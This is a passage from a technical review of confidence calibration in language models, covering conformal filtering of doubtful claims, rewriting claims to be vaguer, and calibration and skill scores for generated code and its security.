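They report that DRAG improves both accuracy and informativeness. By these figures, it loses about 8 points of exact answers and gains 15 points of coarse ones, so it is better overall only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as an exact one. Accuracy also fell much less on rare people and places under DRAG when coarse answers counted. They take this as evidence that models know something about rare subjects, but note that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name.

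GRANOLA pairs informativeness with accuracy, not confidence, but informativeness can be paired with calibration too. A results table would report ECE or Brier score next to average informativeness, and a drop in ECE would be suspect if informativeness also fell. The method needs questions whose most specific answer is known, such as where someone was born, so it doesn't suit most sentences in a biography. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), treats the trade-off between specificity and accuracy as something to control.

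### Whether to leave such claims out of the test

VeriScore's extractor already leaves out text that nobody could check, and there are good reasons to also drop every claim without a clear verdict. Labels that depend on who graded the claim add noise. Majority labels also add bias, because they lower the score of a model that reports genuine disagreement. Collecting several expert opinions for each claim is expensive, and most calibration studies grade thousands of claims. Other researchers can also reproduce a score more easily if it is based on a smaller set of clear claims.

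The main argument against testing only the clear claims is that they may not resemble the rest. Suppose a model gives 0.95 confidence to each of 100 claims. If 70 are clear and 95% of those are true, the model looks perfectly calibrated in a test that drops the others. If judges accept only 60% of the other 30, about 84% of all the claims are true or accepted, which is below the stated 95%. Tomov and colleagues found this kind of difference for confidence methods, whose good reputation comes partly from tests in which every question has one answer. In medicine, the unclear cases may matter most. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, report overconfidence when clinical information is missing.

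Dropping claims before scoring also rewards vagueness. If a model replaces ten doubtful dates with ten phrases such as "a long and distinguished career", the filter removes all ten phrases, and the model's ECE and accuracy both improve.

Few of the five kinds of claim need to be dropped. Annotators can split a partly true claim into parts and write out the possible meanings of an underspecified one, then label the resulting claims as usual. Some vague claims become checkable if the guidelines fix a meaning in advance, for instance that a "renowned" chemist is one with an entry in a national encyclopaedia. For disputed claims, a sample of a few hundred with several judges each would be enough to compute $(p-q)^2$ separately from the main score. Only the undecidable claims have to be dropped, because marking them false would make a model with justified confidence look overconfident. A test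 should report how many claims it drops for each model, since otherwise a model faces no penalty for writing more uncheckable sentences.

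## Removing or weakening the claims a model doubts

A system can also use confidence in each claim to edit an answer before anyone reads it, by deleting doubtful claims or making them vaguer. The edited answer contains less information, but its claims are more likely to be true.

### Dropping claims below a threshold

The simplest edit keeps only the claims with confidence above a threshold, and a language model then turns them back into prose. In the chemist's biography, a threshold of 0.7 keeps her birthplace, university and field (claims A, B and D), which are all true. It drops the year of her doctorate (C, confidence 0.6) and the medal (E, confidence 0.4), which are both false. A threshold of 0.5 also keeps the year, so one of the four remaining claims is false.

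If the confidences are calibrated, the threshold for keeping a claim should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If stating a false claim is five times as bad as leaving out a true one, the threshold should be 5/6, or about 0.83. If every confidence were 0.2 too high, claims at that threshold would be only 63% likely to be true.

Even without calibrated confidences, a system can rank claims by score and drop a fixed share from the bottom. Bouchard and colleagues tested cuts from the lowest-scoring 10% of claims to the lowest 90%. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. Accuracy rose for all five models on both question sets. The gains were generally largest when the score was the share of sampled answers that support a claim, and smallest with question-based scorers.

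The accuracy figures also show what the filter cost. This is the breakdown for every 100 claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies.

| | Before | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| False | 28 | 5 | 23 |

The filter removed 23 of the 28 false claims, but more than half of the claims it deleted were true. With a more accurate model, this kind of filtering deletes more true claims for each false one it removes. If 95 of 100 claims are true, dropping 50 of the 100 deletes at least 45 true claims and at most five false ones.

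Removing the doubted claims leaves about 12 per biography. If 90% of the remaining claims are true and errors are independent, all 12 are true only 28% of the time, so most biographies would still contain an error.

### Choosing the threshold with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that a chosen share of whole answers contains no false claim. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses examples with known outcomes to turn any score into a statement with a known probability of being true.

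1. Collect $n$ questions like those the system will face, have the model answer them, and grade every claim.
2. Give every claim a confidence, by any method.
3. Score each answer by the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims, both at that threshold and at every higher one. This is the highest confidence among the answer's false claims, or 0 if it has none.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.
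5. In new answers, keep only claims with confidence above that value.

With nine graded answers and an error rate of 20%, the position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. Suppose nine biographies of other chemists have these scores.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so Marta Kolvig's biography keeps claims A, B and D. The biography's own score is 0.6, the confidence of the false year, so the 0.70 threshold removes both of its false claims.

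The guarantee assumes that the tenth question comes from the same source as the other nine, so its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are ranked. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the eighth smallest of the other nine, so the threshold removes every false claim. In general, the probability that a filtered answer has no false claim is at least $1-\alpha$ and at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

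The guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random, but the threshold would have to be so high that little text survived. In the example, an error rate of 10% requires a threshold equal to the ninth score, 0.95. This deletes all five of Kolvig's claims, and the empty biography satisfies the guarantee. An error rate of 5% would require at least 19 graded answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets and graded the claims by hand. They measured confidence in each claim by counting how many of five extra sampled answers supported it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. The figures are approximate.

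| Questions | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Google search queries | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The filter removed much more from some biographies than from others. It cut the birth date and a claim about award nominations from the biography of the journalist Michael Valpy but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. It removed everything from a high jumper's biography, and the system advised the reader to use a search engine.

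Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser target that requires at least a given share of the remaining claims to be true. With a share of 70%, Kolvig's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, because three of the four claims above 0.4 are true. They report that the looser target gained little in practice.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over similar questions, so it isn't the probability that a particular answer is free of errors. If the confidences in Kolvig's biography are calibrated and errors are independent, the probability that the three remaining claims are all true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%.

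Like an average calibration score, this average can hide a group of questions with much worse results. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous people and 20% are about obscure people, and that after filtering, 90% of answers about famous people are free of errors but only 40% of answers about obscure people are. The overall rate is 80%, but someone who asks only about obscure people gets an error in 60% of answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover new kinds of questions, so a threshold fitted to biographies might fail on legal advice.

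The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of graded answers, while a real system would normally use one set and keep its threshold. With nine graded answers and distinct scores, about one set in five gives a threshold that works less than 70% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, fitting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Across these splits, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Grading more answers reduces this variation.

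Finally, the guarantee concerns the grader's verdicts. If the grader passes a popular misconception, the filter can keep it without breaking any promise.

### Guarantees for groups, and levels that vary

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses two of these problems: averages can hide poor results for some groups, and the filter can delete too much text.

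For the first, they replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question, such as its topic. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile of the scores from those features. For any list of groups fixed in advance, the result satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{no false claim} \mid \text{question in group } G) = 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } G.$$

They tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of 8,516 people, grouped by the number of views of each person's Wikipedia page. The confidences were poor, so they let the filter leave up to three false claims per biography. With the single threshold, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. The new method kept the error rate near its target in every group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

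Cherian and colleagues train a weighted mixture of confidence scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions, with a target of 90% error-free answers, the trained mixture still removed most claims, keeping 39% on average, compared with 24% for support counts alone.

Their other remedy fixes how much text to keep and lets the promised probability vary. Suppose Kolvig's biography must keep at least 70% of its claims, which means four of the five. The threshold then has to be below 0.6. The highest of the nine scores above that qualifies is the sixth, 0.55, which corresponds to a 60% probability that all four claims are true. But choosing the promised probability to suit each answer invalidates the simple counting argument, so Cherian and colleagues learn the rule for choosing it from separate data and build the chosen value into the quantile regression.

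In one example, a model answers a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The filter deletes nearly the whole answer when the guaranteed probability is fixed at 90%, but keeps nearly all of it at 63%. Across the medical questions, the method retained at least 70% of the claims in most answers, with guaranteed probabilities between 50 and 85%.

A probability that varies between answers is useful only if it is calibrated. Cherian and colleagues therefore guarantee that, among answers in a group whose promised probabilities fall in a given range, the share without false claims matches the average promised probability. This is response-level calibration with a strict target, since every claim in the answer must be true. The match held in their tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, and a language model had written many of the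 references. The tests therefore counted an answer as free of false claims if GPT-3.5 Turbo judged that the reference supported every claim.

Reasoning is harder to filter because its steps depend on one another. On one mathematics problem, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed a wrong step and left an unfinished calculation. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) deals with the opening part of a model's reasoning, which doesn't depend on any later step.

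### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Conformal Linguistic Calibration (CLC), the method of Jiang and colleagues, makes doubtful claims less specific, which changes a text less than deleting them. Suppose that of ten sampled answers, six date Kolvig's doctorate to 1958, two to 1957, one to 1959 and one to 1962. The true year is 1957. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 deletes the claim about the doctorate, because only six of the ten answers agree on 1958. CLC widens the claim until it covers enough of the answers.

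| Answers covered | Samples | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | She took her doctorate in 1958. |
| 1957, 1958 | 8 | She took it in 1957 or 1958. |
| 1957, 1958, 1959 | 9 | She took it in the late 1950s. |

The method works as follows.

1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group those with the same meaning.
2. Start from the most common answer and add the others in order of similarity to it, so that neighbouring years join before distant ones.
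3. Have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of those outside it.
4. Use graded questions to choose how many of the samples the claim has to cover.

One example asks for the largest city in the United States. If the sampled answers are mostly Los Angeles and New York, with some Chicago, the method can answer "a coastal city", which is true, whereas "Los Angeles" is false. Another example asks where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's answer, Kyiv, is wrong, and so is a version that places the birthplace in central or eastern Ukraine. A third version, which says only that the birthplace was a major cultural centre of Ukraine, is right.

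The last step uses the learn-then-test procedure. For each possible level of coverage, it tests statistically whether the error rate could be above a chosen limit, then uses a level that passes. With high probability over the choice of graded questions, the error rate on similar questions is then below the limit. Unlike the basic conformal filter's guarantee, this one accounts for the risk of an unlucky set of graded questions. The limit still applies only to the average error rate across questions.

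Jiang and colleagues applied CLC to Llama 3 8B's answers on SimpleQA and Natural Questions (the search queries in the table above). On both, accuracy rose as the claims covered more samples, and it stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. On SimpleQA, CLC was clearly more accurate than a version that declined to answer its least certain questions. The guarantees on SimpleQA were modest, however. An earlier version of the paper lists error limits from 55% to 95%, so the highest guaranteed accuracy was 45%.

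Jiang and colleagues also report that the small model surpassed GPT-4o, which answers 38.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, by being less specific. But the grader accepts any answer that doesn't contradict the reference. Under its instructions, "Somebody wrote it" is a consistent answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Accuracy measured this way means little without a measure of specificity, like the one in the previous section. They did measure the answers' informativeness, which fell steadily as accuracy rose.

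Because drawing 100 samples per question takes a lot of compute, they also trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite single claims directly, using 3,770 rewrites produced by the full method. The user requests a level of confidence, and the model makes the claim as vague as it estimates is needed to reach that level. The table shows claims rewritten at two levels.

| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
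|---|---|---|
| The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776. | unchanged | unchanged |
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district. | unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India. |
| Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. | He was born in 1994. | His birthday is not a common one. |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals. | He played between 0 and 143. | He played a positive number. |

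On biographies, the rewriter raised the share of supported claims, with larger gains at higher requested levels. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply here, though, because the training questions were not biographies. Jiang and colleagues consider preserving information from every claim a key advantage of their method over filtering. That holds for Kadegaon, but the last two entries in the final column contain no useful information, and deleting those claims would have been better.

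### Guarantees compared with calibrated confidence

The chemist's biography shows what a reader would get from each approach.

| Approach | What the reader sees | What it promises | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidences | five claims with a number each | 60% of claims marked 0.6 are true | no content |
| Conformal filter at 80% | A, B and D | 80% of answers contain no false claim | the doctorate and the medal |
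| Filter with a varying level | A, B, C and D, marked 60% | of answers marked 60%, 60% contain no false claim | the medal |
| Vaguer claims | claims such as "in the late 1950s" | the error rate is below a set limit | precision |

Conformal filtering, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences. Its guarantee can therefore hold for an overconfident model, and it can remove every claim a calibrated model makes. The model in the first section that gives every claim a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated, but nearly all its long answers would contain an error. The threshold would be 0.6, and since no claim is above it, all of them would be removed. Reports of the guarantee should therefore include the share of claims kept, just as reports of ECE should include a measure of ranking.

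Filtered text also doesn't show how doubtful the remaining claims are. With a basic filter at 80%, up to one answer in five still contains a false claim, worded as flatly as the true ones. The editor who can easily check claims is probably better served by the confidence numbers. If she saw "60% for 1958", she could look up the doctorate and correct the year to 1957, but the filtered biography gives her no sign that there was a date to check. Filtering makes more sense for readers who can't check anything, or for a program that passes the text on without anyone reading it.

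## Calibrated confidence in generated code

Cutting a doubtful line from a program usually breaks it because other lines depend on it, whereas a biography can stay readable after an editor cuts a doubtful claim. A single wrong symbol can also make a whole program fail. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) describes a function that GPT-4o wrote to rotate the digits of a number. The instructions called for reversing the digits when the shift was greater than the number of digits, and GPT-4o's only mistake was writing "greater than or equal to".

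Grading code is usually more reliable than grading prose, because a grader can run a program on inputs with known outputs instead of asking a language model whether a source supports a claim. Running two programs also helps show whether they are equivalent, which comparing their text can't do. For example, a function that sorts a list with a library call and one that sorts it with a loop share few words but return the same result for every list.

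### Three meanings of "correct"

Researchers count a program as correct if it passes a set of tests, matches a known fix, or is secure. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, had 14 open models repair 1,041 vulnerabilities (flaws attackers could exploit) in JavaScript and TypeScript code. They graded each repair in three ways. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 72B, along with the calibration error it would have if it gave every repair a confidence of 0.70.

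| A repair is correct if | Share correct | ECE at a constant 0.70 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| it is identical to the developer's fix, apart from spacing | 3.7% | 66 |
| it is closer to the developer's fix than the original code was | 16.0% | 54 |
| an automatic code checker no longer raises the alarm and finds no new problem | 70.2% | 0 |

The same confidence scores are almost perfectly calibrated under one definition of correctness and useless under another. Neither the first definition nor the last is quite what a developer wants, because the first rejects a good repair that uses a different variable name and the last could accept one that deletes the vulnerable feature.

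In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) ask models for a different probability from the one they score. They count a program as secure only if it passes its functional tests and a known attack on it fails, but they ask the model how likely the program is to be secure *assuming* that it passes the functional tests. Of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 35.6% passed those tests and 14.0% were also secure, so about 39% of the working programs were secure. A model that always answered 0.39 would be right on average about the question it was asked, but would be scored as overconfident by 25 points.

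### Weak tests and wrong tests

A test suite checks only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list, and the only test is the list 3, 1, 2. A function that wrongly returns the upper of the two middle values for even-length lists would pass. Weak tests raise measured accuracy, which can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Security tests have the same weakness, because a program that resists one known attack may be vulnerable to another.

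Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source projects. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests rejected a model's correct solutions to all 82, its measured accuracy would be 16 points too low, and a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by the same amount. The rate is probably lower among the unaudited tasks, since OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed.

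The audit also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. A model that has memorized a fix can be both right and confident, so its calibration on that problem is a poor guide to its calibration on new code.

Strict tests can distort studies of security too. When Siddiq and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini examples of secure code and asked it to repair vulnerable programs, it removed the vulnerability in 61% of cases, but only 0.4% of the repaired programs passed every check. The failures came mainly from small differences in output format, such as a missing newline, so a developer might have accepted many of the programs that failed.

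A program can pass tests the model wrote itself and still be wrong, because a model that misreads the request may build the same misreading into both the program and the tests.

### The base-rate trap and the skill score

Giving every program the average pass rate as its confidence is calibrated but uninformative, as the first section showed for claims. If 40% of a model's programs pass their tests, a tool that always gives 0.4 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The **Brier skill score** compares a model's Brier score with that of this constant forecast:

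$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of programs that are correct. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the constant 0.4 scores 0. A negative score means that the model's confidence is worse than the constant. The 100 claims in the first section had a Brier score of 0.189 and 60% were true, so their skill score is 0.21.

The skill score matters especially for code because pass rates vary widely. In Gros and Devanbu's tests, GPT-4o solved 85% of one set of short problems but only 24% of a set from real GitHub projects. A Brier score of 0.12 would give a skill score of 0.06 on the first set and 0.34 on the second.

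Results from Lin and colleagues show how ECE can favour the worse of two signals. They asked CodeLlama 70B to repair 777 ordinary bugs and counted a repair as correct if it exactly matched the developer's. They recalibrated both signals on other repairs. The skill scores follow from the published Brier scores and accuracy.

| Confidence signal | ECE (points) | Brier | Skill | Confidence bins used, of 10 |
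|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all token probabilities | 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Lowest token probability | 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 8 |

The first signal has the lower ECE but no skill. It gives almost every repair a confidence near the model's average accuracy.

Pooling easy and hard problems can inflate the skill score, as it does AUROC. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 85% and the other half 24%, and a tool assigns each problem the pass rate of its half as its confidence. The skill score is 0.38 over all the problems but 0 within each half. Reports should therefore give the score for each dataset as well as the overall score.

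### Token probabilities for whole programs

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for this research. It covers three tasks: writing functions, completing single lines and repairing faulty programs. Its confidence signals include the average and product of the token probabilities over the whole output, recalibrated with Platt scaling. According to Lin and colleagues, this was good enough for most tasks but failed on program repair, where the recalibrated scores were nearly the same for every repair.

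They suspected averaging was to blame. Most of a repair copies the existing code, and the model assigns those tokens probabilities near 1. For example, if a repair has 99 copied tokens with probability 0.99 and one edited token with probability 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.97, compared with 0.99 if the edited token also had probability 0.99. The lowest token probability is 0.2, which clearly reflects the model's low confidence in the edit.

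On the 777 bugs, the lowest token probability had the best Brier score for all 14 models. When the target was an exact match with the developer's fix, its skill scores ranged from about 0.06 to 0.32. It did much worse on vulnerabilities when the target was passing the automatic checker. For two models, the recalibrated scores all fell into a single bin, and for the other 12 the skill score was within about 0.05 of zero. A low token probability shows that the model gave some probability to other edits, which matters a great deal for matching one particular fix but less for passing the checker if several of those edits would pass.

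Using the lowest token probability or a similar signal, instead of the average, also gives developers a wider choice of confidence thresholds. With averaged probabilities, none of CodeLlama 70B's bug repairs had a confidence above 0.44 of matching the developer's fix, so a developer who wanted to see only repairs with at least a 70% chance would see none. With the other signals, usable thresholds reached 0.73.

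Lin and colleagues also tested 900 changes that reviewers had requested in comments. These requests are more varied than bug reports, and a single Platt curve worked badly. When they used the lowest token probability as the confidence score and counted any progress towards the developer's version as correct, the ECE was between 9 and 26 points. They then grouped similar examples and fitted a separate curve to each group, which brought the ECE to 10 points or less for nine of the 14 models. However, they seem to have chosen the grouping settings based on results from the test examples, so some of the gain may not carry over to new code.

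### Self-judgement of working and secure code

Siddiq and colleagues asked three models to write Python programs for 100 security-related tasks, with 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability that its program worked and the probability that it was secure. The table shows averages. The confidences and skill scores are derived from the paper's published figures.

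| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it works | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Share that work | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| ECE (points) | 57 | 43 | 77 |
| Skill | −1.4 | −0.7 | −5.0 |
| Confidence that it is secure | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Share that are secure | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| ECE (points) | 41 | 16 | 24 |
| Skill | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that models estimate security more reliably than functional correctness, perhaps because a program's behaviour depends on details of its environment that the model doesn't have access to, while many vulnerabilities are visible in the code. The skill scores only weakly support this. All six are negative, which means that always predicting the average success rate would have scored better, and GPT-4o-mini's skill is slightly lower for security than for functional correctness. The ECEs are lower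 for security mostly because the models gave lower estimates when asked about it.

Another of the paper's reported improvements in calibration is misleading because of the base rate. When GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before giving a confidence, its ECE for security fell to about 7 points at the highest temperature. But only 12.2% of the programs were secure at that temperature, and always forecasting 12.2% would give a Brier score of 0.107, better than the model's 0.12.

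### Grouping samples by what they do

Resampling extends naturally to code. A system can ask a model for several programs, such as ten functions that compute the median, run them all on the same inputs and group those that return the same outputs.

| Programs | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Output for 4, 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first group is correct and gets a confidence of 0.6. The second returns the upper middle value, and the third forgets to sort the list. Comparing the programs as text could badly underestimate the agreement in the first group, because its six programs might use six different methods. Nobody has to know the correct outputs, since the programs are only compared with one another.

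The choice of inputs matters as much as it does for tests. With only the first list, the first two groups would merge, and three wrong programs would get a confidence of 0.9. If most samples misread the request in the same way, the largest group is wrong no matter how many inputs are tested. The method also needs a safe place to run untrusted code, and it works better for functions that return a value than for changes to a web server or a database. The method is a weak signal for security, because two programs can return the same results to ordinary users and differ only under attack.

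One experiment by Siddiq and colleagues resembles this method but doesn't produce a usable confidence score. They ran all 20 programs for each task on the benchmark's own tests and took the share that were secure as the confidence in each one. The ECE was close to 0 and the Brier score was at most 0.03. For GPT-4o-mini at the highest temperature, that is a skill score of about 0.7. But the same test results supplied both the confidences and the labels, so the good scores show only that programs for the same task tended to pass or fail together. A developer who had those tests could run them on each program and wouldn't need a confidence score. Siddiq and colleagues also note that the method gives every program for a task the same confidence.

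### Finding the line that is wrong

A developer can't use a single confidence score for a whole program to locate likely errors. Gros and Devanbu therefore measured confidence in each line and token, so they had to build labels at that level.

1. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote programs for 1,775 problems from four benchmarks.
2. For each program that failed its tests, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. They could see the failing tests and the reference solution if there was one.
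3. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed all the tests. If neither model succeeded, they used the reference solution.
4. A token counts as correct if the repair leaves it in place and inserts nothing just before it. A line is correct if all its tokens are.

The labels are approximate, because a different repair might have changed other lines. The two models' repairs changed an average of 39% of the tokens in GPT-4o's failed programs, so many were closer to rewrites than to corrections of one symbol. The researchers also discarded 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failed programs because they had no repair or reference solution. Discarding them raised the share of correct programs from 46% to 60%, so a signal recalibrated on the remaining programs would probably be overconfident on the full set.

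They compared four kinds of signal. The first was the lowest token probability in each line. The second was how much of each line reappeared in five more sampled programs. The third was the model's own score for each line, from 0 to 1. The fourth came from probes trained on the activations of two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, as those models read the code. The table shows the results for lines that GPT-4o wrote.

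| Signal | AUROC | ECE before recalibration (points) | Skill before | ECE after | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.61 | 29 | −0.34 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with five samples | 0.72 | 20 | −0.13 | 3 | 0.13 |
| The model's own line scores | 0.75 | 26 | −0.18 | 11 | 0.17 |
| Probe on the 0.5-billion model | 0.76 | 5 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Probe on the 7-billion model | 0.78 | 10 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.22 |

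The token probabilities have the lowest ECE but almost no skill, much like a forecast that always predicts the base rate. The probes are the best signal, even though they read the activations of much smaller models than the one that wrote the code. For single tokens, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model had a skill of 0.17 after recalibration. Gros and Devanbu note that weather services conventionally treat skill above 0.05 as useful for some forecasts.

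These figures pool all four benchmarks, and the probes had trained on problems from each of them. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers tested probes on a benchmark they had not trained on. On the problems from real GitHub projects, the probes' skill after recalibration was 0.08 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger, compared with 0.19 for agreement between samples and 0.03 for the model's own line scores. On the easiest benchmark, the model's own scores did best at 0.36, while agreement reached 0.01 and the probes 0. A developer with labelled examples of similar code is probably better off training a probe, and one without them is better off using agreement between samples, at least for code from real projects.

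The researchers also took a probe trained only on code and tested it on 1,200 natural-language answers, some of which contained hallucinations. It ranked them with an AUROC of 0.72, but it was overconfident, and its skill was only 0.07 after recalibration on that data.

### Security and changes to whole repositories

False confidence about security is especially dangerous because nothing visibly fails. In Siddiq and colleagues' main results, 34% of all the programs GPT-4o-mini wrote were insecure and had a confidence of at least 0.8. The paper's discussion describes this as a third of the *high-confidence* programs being insecure, which understates the problem. Only 14% of all the programs were secure, so even if every secure program had high confidence, at least 71% of the high-confidence programs were insecure.

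They also tested whole-repository changes with 125 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in C, Java, PHP and Python projects. The model received a description of the vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code, then wrote a patch. A patch counted as secure if the project still built, its tests passed and the known attack failed.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
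|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, single programs | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Share secure, single programs | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| Mean confidence, repository patches | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Share secure, repository patches | 16.4% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| ECE, repository patches (points) | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| Insecure patches with confidence of at least 0.8, as a share of all patches | 83% | 70% | 74% |

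The paper attributes the worse calibration partly to dependencies between files, which the models don't take into account. But the share of secure code hardly changed for two of the three models, and the main change was a steep rise in confidence. One possible reason is that the prompt told the model to fix a specific vulnerability, and the model may have assumed that its patch did so. Nearly every insecure patch from GPT-4o-mini had a confidence of at least 0.8, so its scores were little help in choosing which patches to review.

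Patches that didn't build counted as insecure, which explains part of the error, but the ECE was still 50 to 52 points among patches that built. The size of the increase from single programs to repositories is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of ECEs for the single programs (41, 16 and 24 points in one comparison, and 46, 25 and 41 in another). The repository results are worse than either set. They come from three models that wrote each patch in one attempt, two of which were small or old by 2026, so the results may not apply to agents that run the tests and revise their work.

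The most effective remedy in the study was to run the functional tests first and consider the security confidence only for programs that passed. This cut the ECE on single programs from 46 to 29 points for GPT-4o-mini, from 25 to 15 for Gemini and from 41 to 29 for Qwen, but it discarded 46 to 86% of the programs. Part of the improvement comes from making the label match the question, since the models had estimated security assuming that the program worked. Filtering removes that mismatch, so it can't explain the remaining errors.

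Using confidence to trigger repairs worked badly. The system recalibrated the security scores on half the tasks. For the other half, it sent programs with a confidence below 0.5 back to the model for up to three repair attempts. At most 2.4% of these became secure, and the repairs broke about 70% of the working programs from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Low scores can still help a person choose which programs to inspect, even when the model can't fix them.

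### Judging code that already exists

The studies above test a model's confidence in code it has generated. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tests classification, in which a model reads existing code and chooses a label. Each label can be checked against a known answer, so the ordinary definition of calibration applies, with no need to rely on tests or account for equivalent programs. The results are therefore evidence about detecting faults in code, and only indirect evidence about confidence in generated code.

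They fine-tuned seven models, from CodeBERT to 7-billion-parameter models such as CodeLlama, on two tasks. One was to decide whether each of 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects was vulnerable. The other was to classify 33,822 C and C++ programs as having no defect or one of three kinds of failure. They compared 13 confidence and uncertainty signals, each with three recalibration methods, and checked whether the signals helped a system decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person.

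Recalibration often improved calibration scores without consistently improving decisions about which predictions to accept. Some wrong predictions kept high confidence, so an automatic system would accept them. Rathnasuriya and Yang argue that ECE hides such errors because it averages over all predictions, including the doubtful ones that a system would pass to a person anyway. They recommend reporting the error rate among accepted predictions together with the calibration score.

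The models were right about defects 76 to 85% of the time but about vulnerabilities only 60 to 64% of the time, and always choosing the more common label would be right on 54% of the functions. Errors this frequent would distort an evaluation that used such a classifier to grade the security of generated code. If the best vulnerability classifier graded equal numbers of secure and insecure programs and made its mistakes at random, a perfect ranking of the programs would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.64.

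## How calibration varies with length, detail and reasoning in current models

Checking answers with a program avoids the mistakes that language models make when they grade prose. Amit and colleagues do this for long answers with SALT, a benchmark in which a program works out the one correct answer to each question in advance. The answers are usually many items long, and the grader only compares text, so researchers can follow accuracy and confidence from the first item to the last without worrying about answers being wrongly marked.

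### Six tasks with one correct answer

| Task | What the model has to write | Questions | Units per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | the output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 13 |
| Logic | every variable whose truth value follows from the given formulas | 400 | 21 |
| Matrix multiplication | each entry of the product | 300 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 300 | 29 |
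| DNA | the complement of a sequence, swapping A with T and C with G | 300 | 97 |
| Word collection | all the colours (or animals, or weekdays) in a passage, in order | 300 | 20 |

A script splits each answer into units and marks a unit correct only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position of the correct answer. Amit and colleagues average the scores over tasks so that the DNA task, which supplies more than half of the units, doesn't dominate. The average answer has 31 units, compared with about 25 claims in a typical biography.

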